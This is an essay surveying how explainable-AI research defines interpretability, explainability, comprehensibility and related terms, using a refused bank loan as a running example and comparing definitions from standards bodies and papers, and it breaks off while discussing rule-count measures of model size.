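# Comprehensibility and Related Terms in Explainable AI: Definitions, Overlaps and Tests

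## Why more terms were added to interpretability and explainability

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand how AI systems reach their results. Its two main terms are interpretability and explainability. Broadly, interpretability is how far people can understand an AI model, and explainability is how far someone can account for the model's results to other people, often with an explanation added afterwards. Researchers agree on little beyond these broad definitions. They also use several other terms, such as comprehensibility, understandability, plausibility and justifiability, at least one of which was in use long before XAI had a name.

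A refused loan illustrates these terms. A bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and repayments. A learning algorithm searches for a formula or set of rules that fits these records, called a learned model. When the bank enters a new applicant's details, the model returns a 62% chance of repayment. The bank refuses the loan because it lends only above 70%.

The model could be three rules on a sheet of paper, or it could be a neural network, which passes the applicant's details through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Such a network is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs, but the path between them is unknown to them or too complex to follow. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats opacity as relative to a person. The same model may be clear to the engineer who built it and opaque to the loan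 officer. Even the engineer may follow the arithmetic without knowing why those inputs should predict repayment.

An explanation is whatever the bank offers to account for the refusal. For a black box, it often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, or from estimates of how much each input mattered, so it can be wrong. Suppose the bank's letter gives high debts as the reason, but the network marked the applicant down for their postcode. The letter is easy to understand but lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes the US credit regulation that requires a lender who turns someone down to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

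A printout of every number in the network would have the opposite fault. It would leave out nothing about the model, but no applicant could use it. Afroogh and colleagues use this tension to argue against explaining black boxes at all. They reason that if the second model were completely faithful, it would be equivalent to the original, and the original would no longer be a black box. They conclude that any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The argument works best against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. "Your postcode lowered your score" leaves out nearly everything about the model but can still be true. The bank can check it, at least roughly, by changing the postcode and running the model again.

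### Two official pairs of definitions

Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, defined both terms in *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report numbered TR 29119-11 and intended mainly for software testers who are new to AI. It defines interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works", and explainability as the level of understanding how the system came up with a given result. For the bank, interpretability would mean knowing how its neural network turns applicants' details into scores, and explainability would mean knowing how this applicant came to get 62%.

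The other pair is in Broniatowski's report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as IR 8367. Broniatowski starts from experimental psychology, where interpretation and explanation are different mental processes. An interpretation relates a model's output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output.

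| | ISO/IEC | Broniatowski, for NIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Understanding how the underlying technology works | Relating an output to the system's purpose and to users' goals, values and preferences |
| Explainability | Understanding how the system came up with a given result | Describing accurately the mechanism that led to an output |

Broniatowski gives an example similar to the refused loan, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental application. The explanation gives the type of model, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the applicant's details, converted into a probability), and its weights. Anyone who puts the applicant's details into the equation gets a probability below the cut-off. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history. From this, the applicant can see what to do, and anyone can see why a landlord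 would care without knowing any machine learning. A shorter example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

The ISO/IEC and Broniatowski definitions of explainability are close, since both concern how a particular result came about, but their definitions of interpretability conflict. An engineer who knows every layer of a network has a highly interpretable model in the ISO/IEC sense, whereas Broniatowski would call that knowledge an explanation. A loan applicant who learns that they should build up a credit history has an interpretation in Broniatowski's sense, even though they don't know how the technology works. A bank that promised an "interpretable" model could therefore meet one definition without meeting the other.

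Writers also disagree about who explanations and interpretations are for. In Broniatowski's scheme, explanations mostly suit technical staff, who can use them for debugging, and interpretations suit users. Afroogh and colleagues, writing five years later, reverse this. In their scheme, explanations are meant to make decisions understandable to end-users, and interpretations are meant to show developers and domain experts how the model works internally. They offer these as working definitions for their own paper and report that the field still has no consistent usage.

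Neither official document has the authority to settle this. An ISO/IEC technical report provides a different kind of information from a standard, such as a account of the state of the art, and its definitions apply for the purposes of that document. The NIST report is one researcher's argument for a distinction that, the report notes, computer scientists often ignore. A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), keeps both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its full title and has an annex on how explainability interacts with related concepts.

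Broniatowski doubts that this confusion over terms is peculiar to AI. Engineers have long had the same problem with the "ilities", desirable properties of complex systems such as flexibility and survivability. People use one word for several concepts and several words for one concept, and the properties are hard to measure in a standard way because they depend on context and on what the people involved value. If Broniatowski is right, better definitions will help only partly, and someone will also have to specify whose understanding matters and for what purpose.

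### Comprehensibility before explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues date XAI as a formal field to 2016, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched a programme on black-box models. By then, comprehensibility (how far people can take in and use what a model has learned) had been a stated goal of machine learning for more than thirty years.

The usual starting point is the comprehensibility postulate in Michalski's *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), which sets conditions on the results of induction, meaning the general descriptions drawn from examples. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues quote it in full in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Under the postulate, these results should be symbolic descriptions, "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases. Each component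 should be understandable as a single "chunk" of information and translate directly into natural language, and the description should also relate quantities to qualitative concepts.

In the bank example, the postulate favours a rule such as "refuse if the applicant has a heavy debt burden and has recently missed a payment", because an experienced loan officer might write it. "Heavy debt burden" is a single chunk that stands for a quantity, such as debts above half of yearly income. A weighted sum of two hundred variables fails the postulate, even if it predicts better, because a loan officer would not describe borrowers that way.

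Michalski's postulate is fairly clear as a goal but underspecified as a test. It depends on what an expert *might* produce, and two loan officers could well produce different rules. It also gives no measure of similarity and no threshold for how similar a description must be to the expert's. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that Michalski thought the postulate crucial, but that researchers since then have rarely addressed it beyond equating comprehensibility with simplicity.

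Eleven years after Michalski, the French computer scientist Yves Kodratoff made the case for comprehensibility in *The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (1994). He describes preparing a talk on industrial uses of machine learning and finding that they had almost nothing in common except that users demanded results they could comprehend. The more comprehensible the results, the more enthusiastic the users were. The applications otherwise ranged from those needing very simple algorithms to those needing the most complex ones available, and they differed in how much noise their data had and how much they could tolerate. Kodratoff had been looking for a different answer, but this is still one researcher's impression, with no survey behind it.

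Kodratoff's manifesto went out to the data-mining community in May 1994 through the newsletter KDD Nuggets, with a call for papers for a workshop on comprehensibility. Kodratoff concluded that researchers should stop giving "absolute supremacy" to the accuracy of results and the complexity of algorithms, but saw an obstacle in the fact that "we do not understand comprehensibility!" Fürnkranz and colleagues quote the manifesto's central request, to "find objective definitions of what comprehensibility is", and its slogan, a search for "probably approximate comprehensible learning". The slogan plays on "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical theory that defines exactly when a learner's predictions are good enough, because comprehensibility had no such theory. Fürnkranz and colleagues thought little had changed by 2018, and they cite Zachary Lipton's 2016 complaint that interpretability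 was still ill-defined.

Meanwhile, accuracy was much easier to measure than comprehensibility. The bank sets aside 1,000 past loans that were not used to train the model, runs the model on them and counts the correct predictions. If 870 are correct, the accuracy is 87%. The count takes seconds, needs no volunteers and comes out the same whoever does it. Measuring comprehensibility requires volunteers, and someone has to decide who they should be, how long they get with the model and what they must do to show that they have understood it.

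In the 1980s, Donald Michie defined machine learning by both predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the machine learned. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that definitions from the 1990s, such as Tom Mitchell's, kept only accuracy because only accuracy was easy to measure, and that this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. They may be biased, since they work on inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules a person can read. Statistical methods also spread because they predicted well.

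Data mining offers a partial check on their account, because its definition kept the older goal. In 1996 Usama Fayyad and colleagues defined knowledge discovery as the search for patterns that are valid, novel, potentially useful and "ultimately understandable". According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, researchers assessed validity with significance tests and held-out data, novelty by comparing patterns with expected values, and usefulness with objective functions and cost functions, but they gave understandability the least attention. The lack of a measure therefore seems to have mattered more than the wording of any definition. Fürnkranz and colleagues also attribute the lack of attention partly to researchers' tendency to equate interpretability with the use of decision trees and rule sets. If a model is interpretable because of its form, there seems to be nothing left to test.

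Neural networks made that assumption harder to maintain. In the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik aimed to produce a description of a trained network that is comprehensible "yet classifies instances in the same way as the network". Their description was a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. It is easy to measure how often the tree and the network agree by running both on the same cases. Agreement is weaker than full faithfulness, since the tree could refuse the same applicants as the network for different reasons. Testing whether the tree is comprehensible raises Kodratoff's problem.

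Researchers also added terms because a model can be easy to understand in one sense but not in another. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones. Anyone could apply it, but it doesn't fit anything people know about weather. Just calling the model "interpretable" hides this difference. Having one term for being able to use a model and another for its agreement with existing knowledge helps, but doesn't provide a test for either quality.

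### What a testable criterion has to state

Kodratoff's demand for an objective definition is easier to meet if it is treated as a demand for a testable criterion. Such a criterion specifies what is being tested, for which people (if any), by what procedure, and what result would count as failure. The claim "This model is interpretable" specifies only the first of these.

In the example of the bank's model, the sentence could be about the whole network, the single refusal, or the letter that explains the refusal, and a bank could do well on one of these and badly on the others. Kodratoff already wanted comprehensibility of both the software and its results, which are different things to test.

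The sentence also doesn't specify an audience. Broniatowski says a designer has to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?", and an engineer, a loan officer and an applicant would answer differently about the same network. Some criteria don't depend on the audience. For example, a bank might require only that a model have no more than ten rules, which a clerk or a program can check by counting. This is a legitimate criterion, but meeting it doesn't show that loan officers understand the model.

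The bank could also choose among several test procedures. It could count the model's rules, ask loan officers whether they feel they understand the model, or give them new applications and see whether they can work out the model's decision. These tests can easily give different results. For example, a loan officer may feel quite sure of a rule and still misapply it.

According to ISO/IEC, the main difficulty in testing AI systems is the test oracle problem, in which testers struggle to establish what result to expect and so cannot tell whether a test has passed. The problem is severe for interpretability. The ISO/IEC definition refers to a "level" of understanding but sets no level that a model must reach, so testers cannot tell from the definition alone whether a model has failed.

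A fully specified test of interpretability might have a bank's loan officers study the model's rules for ten minutes and then use them to classify twenty new applications without help. The model fails if the officers get fewer than eighteen right on average. These numbers are arbitrary, and another bank could reasonably choose others or require only that officers do better with this model than with its rival. But once the test is specified, two people who disagree about whether the model is interpretable can run it to find out.

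Filling in the parts does not guarantee a good test. "No more than ten rules" is testable, but a model could meet this limit with ten rules that no loan officer can follow. The number of rules is then a proxy measure, an easily measured quantity used in place of the understanding it is supposed to indicate. To learn whether shorter models are easier for loan officers to use, the bank has to try them with loan officers.

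## How the terms are defined and where they overlap

Before a bank can test a model with its loan officers, it has to decide what the officers should be able to do with it. That would be easier if each kind of understanding had its own name, but the existing terms overlap. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list seventeen common terms, from "transparency" and "intelligibility" to "sensemaking" and "explicability", and note that researchers often use them interchangeably. Some of the definitions they found are circular, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, quote thirteen publications. Among these, Miller equates interpretability with explainability, while Molnar calls explainability a stronger term that requires interpretability and some additional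 context.

Several researchers have tried to distinguish the terms. Much of the disagreement between their schemes comes from what they think people should understand, which may be the model's inner workings, a single decision, or the text that explains the decision.

### Seeing inside a system and reasoning about its output

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) first studied how researchers use words such as "explain". They searched ten years of proceedings from conferences on language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science for these words and looked at which words appeared nearby. Sometimes researchers wanted to know how a system works, and sometimes how one input led to one output. Doran and colleagues gave each aim its own category.

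"What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?" calls a system opaque if the user cannot see how it turns inputs into outputs, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because inspecting them gives no insight. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand the mathematics that connects inputs to outputs. For example, a user can compare the weights in a regression model to see which inputs matter most. According to the paper, most users probably could not do this with a deep neural network.

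A comprehensible system emits symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and the user reasons from these symbols. For example, the symbols may name objects in an image, which a user recognises as things often found in a factory. The system's inner workings can remain opaque. How comprehensible it is depends on how easily the user can put the symbols together, so comprehensibility comes in degrees and varies between users.

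Doran and colleagues use a doctor as an example. Most patients see a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. The doctor is comprehensible when they tell the patient about a few high-level indicators from the tests without explaining how the tests work. With colleagues, the same doctor can outline the technical path from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, which makes the doctor interpretable. Doran and colleagues add that a complete account may not be desirable, since a doctor might spare a patient worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

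Doran and colleagues were not satisfied with either category, because both leave a person to turn the weights or symbols into an explanation, and two analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. Their fourth category, "truly explainable" systems, would produce the explanation automatically. A reasoning engine would combine the symbols with a knowledge base about how concepts relate and output a line of reasoning. In the bank's case, the symbols might be "missed payment in March" and "two new credit cards", and the knowledge base might contain the rule that borrowing more while missing payments is a warning sign. They proposed this as a research direction and did not build such a system.

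This scheme requires interpretable systems, but not comprehensible ones, to be transparent. However, "transparent" is ambiguous. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, use a car as an example. Asked how transparent a car is, developers would think of the pistons and how the parts make up the engine, while legislators would think of what the driver gets to know about starting, stopping and steering. Berente and colleagues, in one of the thirteen publications that Zschech and colleagues quote, define transparency as the owner's willingness to disclose. In that sense, even the unusable printout of every number in the bank's network would be very transparent.

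### Understandability as the root term or as a synonym

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues organise the vocabulary around understandability, which they treat as equivalent to intelligibility. It is a model's capacity to make a person understand how it works, without any need to explain its internal structure. They define the other terms by way of this one:

- Comprehensibility is a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that people can understand.
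- Interpretability is the ability to explain, or to provide meaning, in terms that a person can understand.
- A model is transparent if it is understandable by itself. This comes in three kinds, depending on whether a person can simulate the whole model, make sense of its separate parts, or follow the algorithm that trained it.
- Explainability refers to the details and reasons that a model gives a certain audience "to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

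The explicit mention of an audience is probably the most useful part of these definitions, but they are not fully consistent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first describe interpretability as passive, meaning how much sense a model makes to an observer, and explainability as active, meaning what the model does to clarify itself. They then define interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active. Their use of understandability also shifts, from understanding how the model works to understanding a decision it made. A loan officer could understand why the bank refused one applicant without understanding the model.

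They also leave "understand" undefined and concede that it is hard to gauge objectively whether someone has understood something. They suggest measuring how far a method simplifies the model or its outputs, so they again rely on the proxy measure.

In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, Bibal and Frénay (2016) sorted the terms by how their measurements depend on each other. In their diagram, an arrow from term A to term B means that measuring B requires measuring A first. A double-headed arrow means that measuring either term amounts to measuring the other. They found that authors used understandability and comprehensibility as strict synonyms of interpretability. Some authors also distinguished "mental fit", a person's ability to grasp and evaluate a model, from "data fit", the model's predictive accuracy.

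Usability, acceptability, interestingness and justifiability form a different group of terms, which depend on interpretability but are distinct from it. A medical expert has to understand a model before judging whether it agrees with existing medical knowledge (justifiability). A decision tree with three nodes is probably interpretable, but the expert may still reject it as too simple for the disease. Fürnkranz and colleagues likewise distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which concerns whether people accept a model.

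This is a more practical way to find overlaps than comparing dictionary definitions, since two terms overlap completely if the same test measures both. One of the arrows looks doubtful, though. Bibal and Frénay hold that an acceptable model must be interpretable. That may be true of medical experts choosing a diagnostic model, but the patients in the doctor example routinely accept diagnoses whose technical basis they couldn't follow.

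Bibal and Frénay also report two conditions from Rüping's 2006 thesis that the later schemes mostly lack. An interpretable model must be reasonably accurate, because otherwise a trivial rule with no connection to the data would count. The time a person has to understand the model must also be limited, because with unlimited time anyone could arguably understand any model. For a bank whose officers have ten minutes per application, the time limit may matter more than the choice between "comprehensible" and "understandable".

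### What the reader contributes

Sokol and Flach give the reader a larger part. They divide the vocabulary into properties of a system (transparency, comprehensibility, interpretability and so on), roles that information can play (justification, evidence, reason) and actions that people take with it (interpret, rationalise, make sense of). The properties don't amount to understanding. Explainability, their preferred term, does, because they define it as insights that lead to understanding. Sokol, in *Defining Explainability*, a set of lecture slides, writes the relationship as an equation:

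Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

Transparency here means insight, however complex, into how a system operates. Background knowledge is whatever the person already knows about the subject, the setting and machine learning. Reasoning is the processing of the insight, which a person or an algorithm can do. The vertical bar means "given", as it does in probability theory, and Sokol labels the whole right-hand side "understanding". The equation is shorthand for the claim that people can fail to understand a model for three reasons, because they can't see enough of it, lack the knowledge to interpret what they see, or can't reason through what they see. It can't be used for calculation, since none of its parts has a unit.

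One of Sokol's examples is a small linear model, or weighted sum:

score = 0.2 + 0.25x₁ + 0.7x₄ − 0.2x₅ − 0.9x₇

For a case with x₁ = 0.4, x₄ = 1, x₅ = ½ and x₇ = ⅓, the four inputs contribute +0.1, +0.7, −0.1 and −0.3. Added to the starting value of 0.2, they give a score of 0.6. The whole model is visible, but someone who doesn't know how to read weights could still misinterpret it. They might think x₇ mattered most because it has the largest weight, when x₄ contributed more than twice as much in this case. Sokol and Flach say that a reader also has to know whether the inputs are on comparable scales and how correlations between inputs affect the weights.

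Decision trees show how people's reasoning about a transparent model can fail. A shallow tree is transparent, and it is explainable to someone who knows how to follow it and what its questions mean. As the tree grows, it stays transparent, but many people can no longer work through it. Sokol and Flach suggest handing part of the reasoning to an algorithm. It could search the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their debts had been below half of their yearly income. Even small trees can mislead. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training assumed that the question at the top of the tree was the most important.

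Sokol and Flach argue that being able to reproduce a model's output (simulatability) doesn't prove understanding. They cite John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. They propose something like an oral exam, in which a machine questions people about what it has explained. The questions would have to be new, since a student who has memorised the textbook can pass an exam and still fail at a related problem. The exam makes their scheme more testable than most, although they don't say what score counts as understanding.

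### The argument that the extra terms are redundant

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, think most of these terms are unnecessary. They keep explainability as the overall goal and divide it into interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the explanation, and fidelity, which is their word for faithfulness. Each has two conditions:

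- An interpretable explanation is clear, in that it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases, and parsimonious, in that it is compact.
- A faithful explanation is complete, in that it gives enough information to compute the output for a given input, and sound, in that it is true to the model.

Markus and colleagues don't treat comprehensibility, understandability or intelligibility as goals separate from interpretability. Other authors already use the first two as synonyms for interpretability. Intelligibility has a narrower meaning, which is how well a person can predict the effect of a change on the output. Markus and colleagues regard this as one way to measure interpretability.

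This is a good rule for keeping a vocabulary small, and it seems right about intelligibility. If the bank asks its officers what would happen to an applicant with lower debts, it is testing whether they understand the model, and the test doesn't need its own abstract noun. But without that noun, readers can no longer tell from the word "interpretability" which test someone ran, so whoever ran it has to name the test separately.

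Markus and colleagues also see no practical need for Doran and colleagues' distinction between interpretable systems, which are open, and comprehensible ones, which can be closed. They argue that being unable to inspect a model's inner workings limits how accurate an explanation can be, and that fidelity already covers accuracy.

I don't think this reply quite works, because access and fidelity can come apart.

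A lender could keep its model secret and still send an applicant a true and sufficient reason, for example that it refuses everyone with two missed payments this year. Another lender could publish its whole network and send letters that don't reflect how the network makes decisions. Access also determines who can check an explanation. If the model is secret, the lender can check the letter against it, but the applicant has to take the letter on trust.

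Clarity and parsimony have a different weakness because they are defined without reference to a reader. A short, consistent explanation in Latin would meet both conditions even if the reader knew no Latin. Markus and colleagues accept that usefulness depends on the user. They chose these conditions because definitions that start from the user tend to leave "understandable" undefined, which is a fair criticism of the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

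### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled what the terms mean. Ten of the fifteen people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of its output in a particular case. That is close to the ISO/IEC definition, but the paper also reports no clear consensus in the literature. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes three camps. Some researchers think explainability requires interpretability, others think that explainable models are always interpretable but that interpretable models are not always explainable, and others use the words interchangeably.

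Several new papers propose definitions of their own:

- Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, keep the terms of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues but extend them to software in general. They tie comprehensibility to how a system presents an explanation and interpretability to the explanation's content.
- Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for how well people can connect that structure to existing scientific knowledge. They set intelligibility and understandability aside for simplicity.
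- Zhong defines interpretability as how far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. Five further definitions apply these to data, models, results, later analyses and explanations.
- *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) applies understandability to the inputs, before anyone has built a model. It concerns how far users feel they can comprehend what an input means and how it might relate to the outcome.

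"Interpretability" can refer to the content of an explanation, the structure of a model, or an observer's understanding of almost anything. Gambhir and colleagues use Newton's law of gravity to show how much these meanings can differ. In their sense, the law is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or is set to 1, because the law's form is the same. They treat whether the value fits what physicists know as a matter of explainability, which is close to what other authors call justifiability.

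There is more agreement that a definition should lead to a test. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, complain that existing definitions don't say how to verify interpretability. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation. The main one compares two ways to reach an answer. In the first, someone translates an applicant's file into terms the loan officer understands, and the officer predicts the decision. In the second, the model decides and someone translates its decision. If both always give the same answer, the officer can predict the model.

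Nobody can check "always" against every possible input, since even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. The second condition therefore requires the model to work from a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the task. The third requires the model's concepts to mean the same as the user's, so that "heavy debt burden" covers the same applicants for both. The fourth requires a kind of model the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues regard prediction as essential but not enough, since a person could predict the outputs without understanding the internal behaviour. They hypothesise that the four conditions together are enough.

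Leue and colleagues build testing into their definition of an explanation, which must be provably correct and must "measurably" help a member of the target group to understand. Under this definition, a false statement doesn't count as an explanation. Their running example is a smart coffee machine that reports that an order failed because the machine was cleaning itself. Engineers can plausibly prove such a message correct from the machine's design. It is much less clear how a bank would prove that a reason extracted from a neural network is correct. Leue and colleagues also don't specify how to measure the gain in understanding.

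Researchers also disagree about whether tests need human participants. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) allows user studies for claims that a person can predict a model's behaviour, but holds that once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is a formal property that needs no user study. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard explainability as fundamentally about people and want researchers to test whether explanations help someone do a specific task. Both papers still call for claims that an experiment or proof could refute.

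### Three models under four definitions

To see the differences, suppose the bank is considering three models. The first is a decision tree with five leaves, which sorts applicants into five groups using at most four questions per applicant. The second is a linear model with 2,000 weights, one for each detail in a long credit history. The third is a language model that takes the applicant's file as input and generates a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

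Some of the judgements below come from the papers themselves. For example, Doran and colleagues list decision trees and regression models as interpretable, and Gambhir and colleagues class common proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable. The other judgements come from applying the papers' definitions to the bank's models.

| | Doran and colleagues | Sokol and Flach | Markus and colleagues | Gambhir and colleagues |
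| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-leaf decision tree | Interpretable | Explainable to someone who can read a tree and knows what the questions mean | Explainable: clear, compact and faithful by design | Interpretable; explainable if the questions fit what lenders know |
| Linear model with 2,000 weights | Interpretable to a user who understands weighted sums | Probably not explainable until an algorithm condenses it | Not interpretable, because it is not compact | Readable in form but long; explainable only if the weights fit what lenders know |
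| Language model that states its reasons | Comprehensible but not interpretable | Explainable only if the reasons give real insight into the model | The reasons may be interpretable; the system is explainable only if they are also faithful | Neither, if the model is proprietary |

The definitions conflict most plainly over the linear model. Doran and colleagues set no limit on size, so a model with 2,000 weights is as interpretable as one with four, while Markus and colleagues require an explanation to be compact. Each definition suits a different question. A loan officer who wants to know whether a certain postcode lowers the score can get at least a rough answer by finding one weight. Working out an applicant's score by hand from 2,000 weights, at ten seconds per multiplication, would take more than five hours.

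The four definitions mostly agree about the tree, but only because its questions are sensible. Suppose one question were whether the application arrived on an odd-numbered day. The tree would be just as explainable under Markus and colleagues' definition, since it would still be clear, compact and faithful. Under Gambhir and colleagues' definition, it would be interpretable but not explainable, because nothing known about lending makes an odd-numbered date relevant.

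The verdicts on the language model range from "comprehensible" to "neither", partly because they concern different things. Doran and colleagues' category depends on the text the model produces. Gambhir and colleagues' verdict depends on access to the model's internal workings, so their stated reason wouldn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. A bank that buys only "explainable" systems could defend either buying or rejecting the language model, depending on which paper it cited.

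### Language models that give reasons

Language models are also a hard case for Doran and colleagues' 2017 definition of a comprehensible system, because the definition doesn't require the symbols that accompany an output to reflect how the system produced it. Their examples included visualisations of what parts of an image network respond to, which came from the network's own workings. A language model that refuses a loan can write a paragraph explaining why. The paragraph consists of symbols, accompanies the output, and is easy for a loan officer to relate to the applicant's file. The model therefore counts as highly comprehensible, even if the paragraph has nothing to do with how it reached its decision.

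Suppose the bank keeps its neural network and adds a separate program to write the letters. This program receives only the file and the decision, and picks whichever reason a loan officer would find most natural. Its letters could be easy to read without being faithful, like the letter that cited debts when the real reason was the postcode. The combined system is as comprehensible as one that reports the true reasons, and possibly more so, since true reasons can be awkward.

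Doran and colleagues leave users to relate inputs to an output with their own knowledge and intuition, and accept that some may be willing to draw arbitrary connections. Their description therefore doesn't support the argument that symbols let a user "relate" the two only if the relation is real. This gap in the definition is easy to miss in the doctor example, because readers assume that the doctor knows the grounds for the diagnosis and is simplifying them honestly.

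Their "truly explainable" category also doesn't ensure that an explanation gives the network's actual reason for a decision. A language model appears to meet their requirement because it writes out a whole line of reasoning, so nobody has to assemble one. Their own design had a separate reasoning engine and knowledge base, which would at least let people check whether each step follows. But a valid argument for refusing an applicant doesn't show that the network refused the applicant for that reason.

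Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that generative models' explanations may sound coherent without reflecting what the model does, and Zhong similarly holds that fluent wording alone doesn't establish faithfulness. Adding fidelity as a separate requirement, as Markus and colleagues do, addresses this problem. The requirement is probably the best argument for their scheme, since it excludes the letter-writing program. It also means that nobody can classify a language model just by reading the reasons it gives.

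There is no single agreed test of fidelity. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness for chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out. For other kinds of explanation, a method can pass some faithfulness tests and fail others. Even the bank's rough check, changing an input and running the model again, can be inconclusive. If the letter gives high debts as the reason and the model still rejects the applicant after the bank lowers the debts in the file, the letter might be false, or the applicant might have a second problem that was enough on its own for a refusal.

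### What the definitions leave out

The definitions specify what is being tested better than they specify the other three parts of a testable criterion, but they differ on what it is. Doran and colleagues classify systems, Markus and colleagues assess explanations, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues refer sometimes to the model and sometimes to its decisions.

Most of the definitions also mention a user or an audience but don't specify who that is. "Given a certain audience" doesn't tell the bank whether to recruit loan officers or applicants for a test. Leue and colleagues require an explanation to help *any* representative of the target group, which may be stricter than they intended. Under a literal reading, an explanation would fail if it confused a single applicant.

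Fewer papers give a procedure for testing whether a definition is met. Doran and colleagues give none, and Zhong states that the new definitions are not measurement scales. Bibal and Frénay show which measurements depend on which, but this assumes that interpretability can be measured. Sokol and Flach offer their questioning dialogue, and Barbiero and colleagues offer a comparison between the user's predictions and the model's outputs. Unusually, Barbiero and colleagues also imply what would count as failure. The predictions and outputs must agree on every input, so a single wrong prediction breaks the condition. This is clear but so demanding that a bank would want to allow some errors.

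Many explainability papers don't formally define what they are trying to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of their goal, while 77% proposed a new method. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Their checklist for future papers includes whether any experiment could refute the main claim.

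At least one older definition, Muggleton and colleagues' comprehensibility score, comes much closer to a full criterion. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites it as one counterexample to Molnar's statement that interpretability has no mathematical definition. The score is the mean accuracy with which people from a stated population, after briefly studying a program, classify new cases with it. This specifies what is tested, on whom and how, but the tester still has to decide how long "briefly" is and what score counts as failing.

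## Measuring the model itself: size, form and computational difficulty

Calculating Muggleton and colleagues' comprehensibility score requires volunteers, so a bank that retrains its model every month would have to recruit them every month. Computing a criterion from the model alone would take less effort. Researchers have proposed several such criteria, from counting a model's rules to proving theorems about how hard its decisions are to explain. The criteria are precise enough that two people who apply one to the same model should get the same result, but it is less clear how closely the results track what people understand.

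### Counting rules, conditions and leaves

Take a very small decision tree for loans. The first question is whether the applicant recently missed a payment, and anyone who did gets a refusal. The next question, for everyone else, is whether they have heavy debts. Only people with heavy debts reach the last question, which is whether they have a steady job. The tree is equivalent to four rules:

- Missed payment: refuse.
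- No missed payment, no heavy debts: lend.
- No missed payment, heavy debts, steady job: lend.
- No missed payment, heavy debts, no steady job: refuse.

The tree has three questions and four leaves, the endpoints that hold a decision. Its depth is three because the longest path to a decision has three questions. The rules have 1, 2, 3 and 3 conditions, a total of nine and an average of 2.25 per rule.

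The bank could make the same decisions with a shorter text: refuse anyone who missed a payment, refuse anyone with heavy debts and no steady job, and lend to everyone else. This version has two rules, three conditions and a default, so it would meet a limit of five conditions that the longer version exceeds. Treating them differently may be reasonable, since officers may well find the shorter version easier. But anyone who sets a size limit has to specify the form in which to measure the model.

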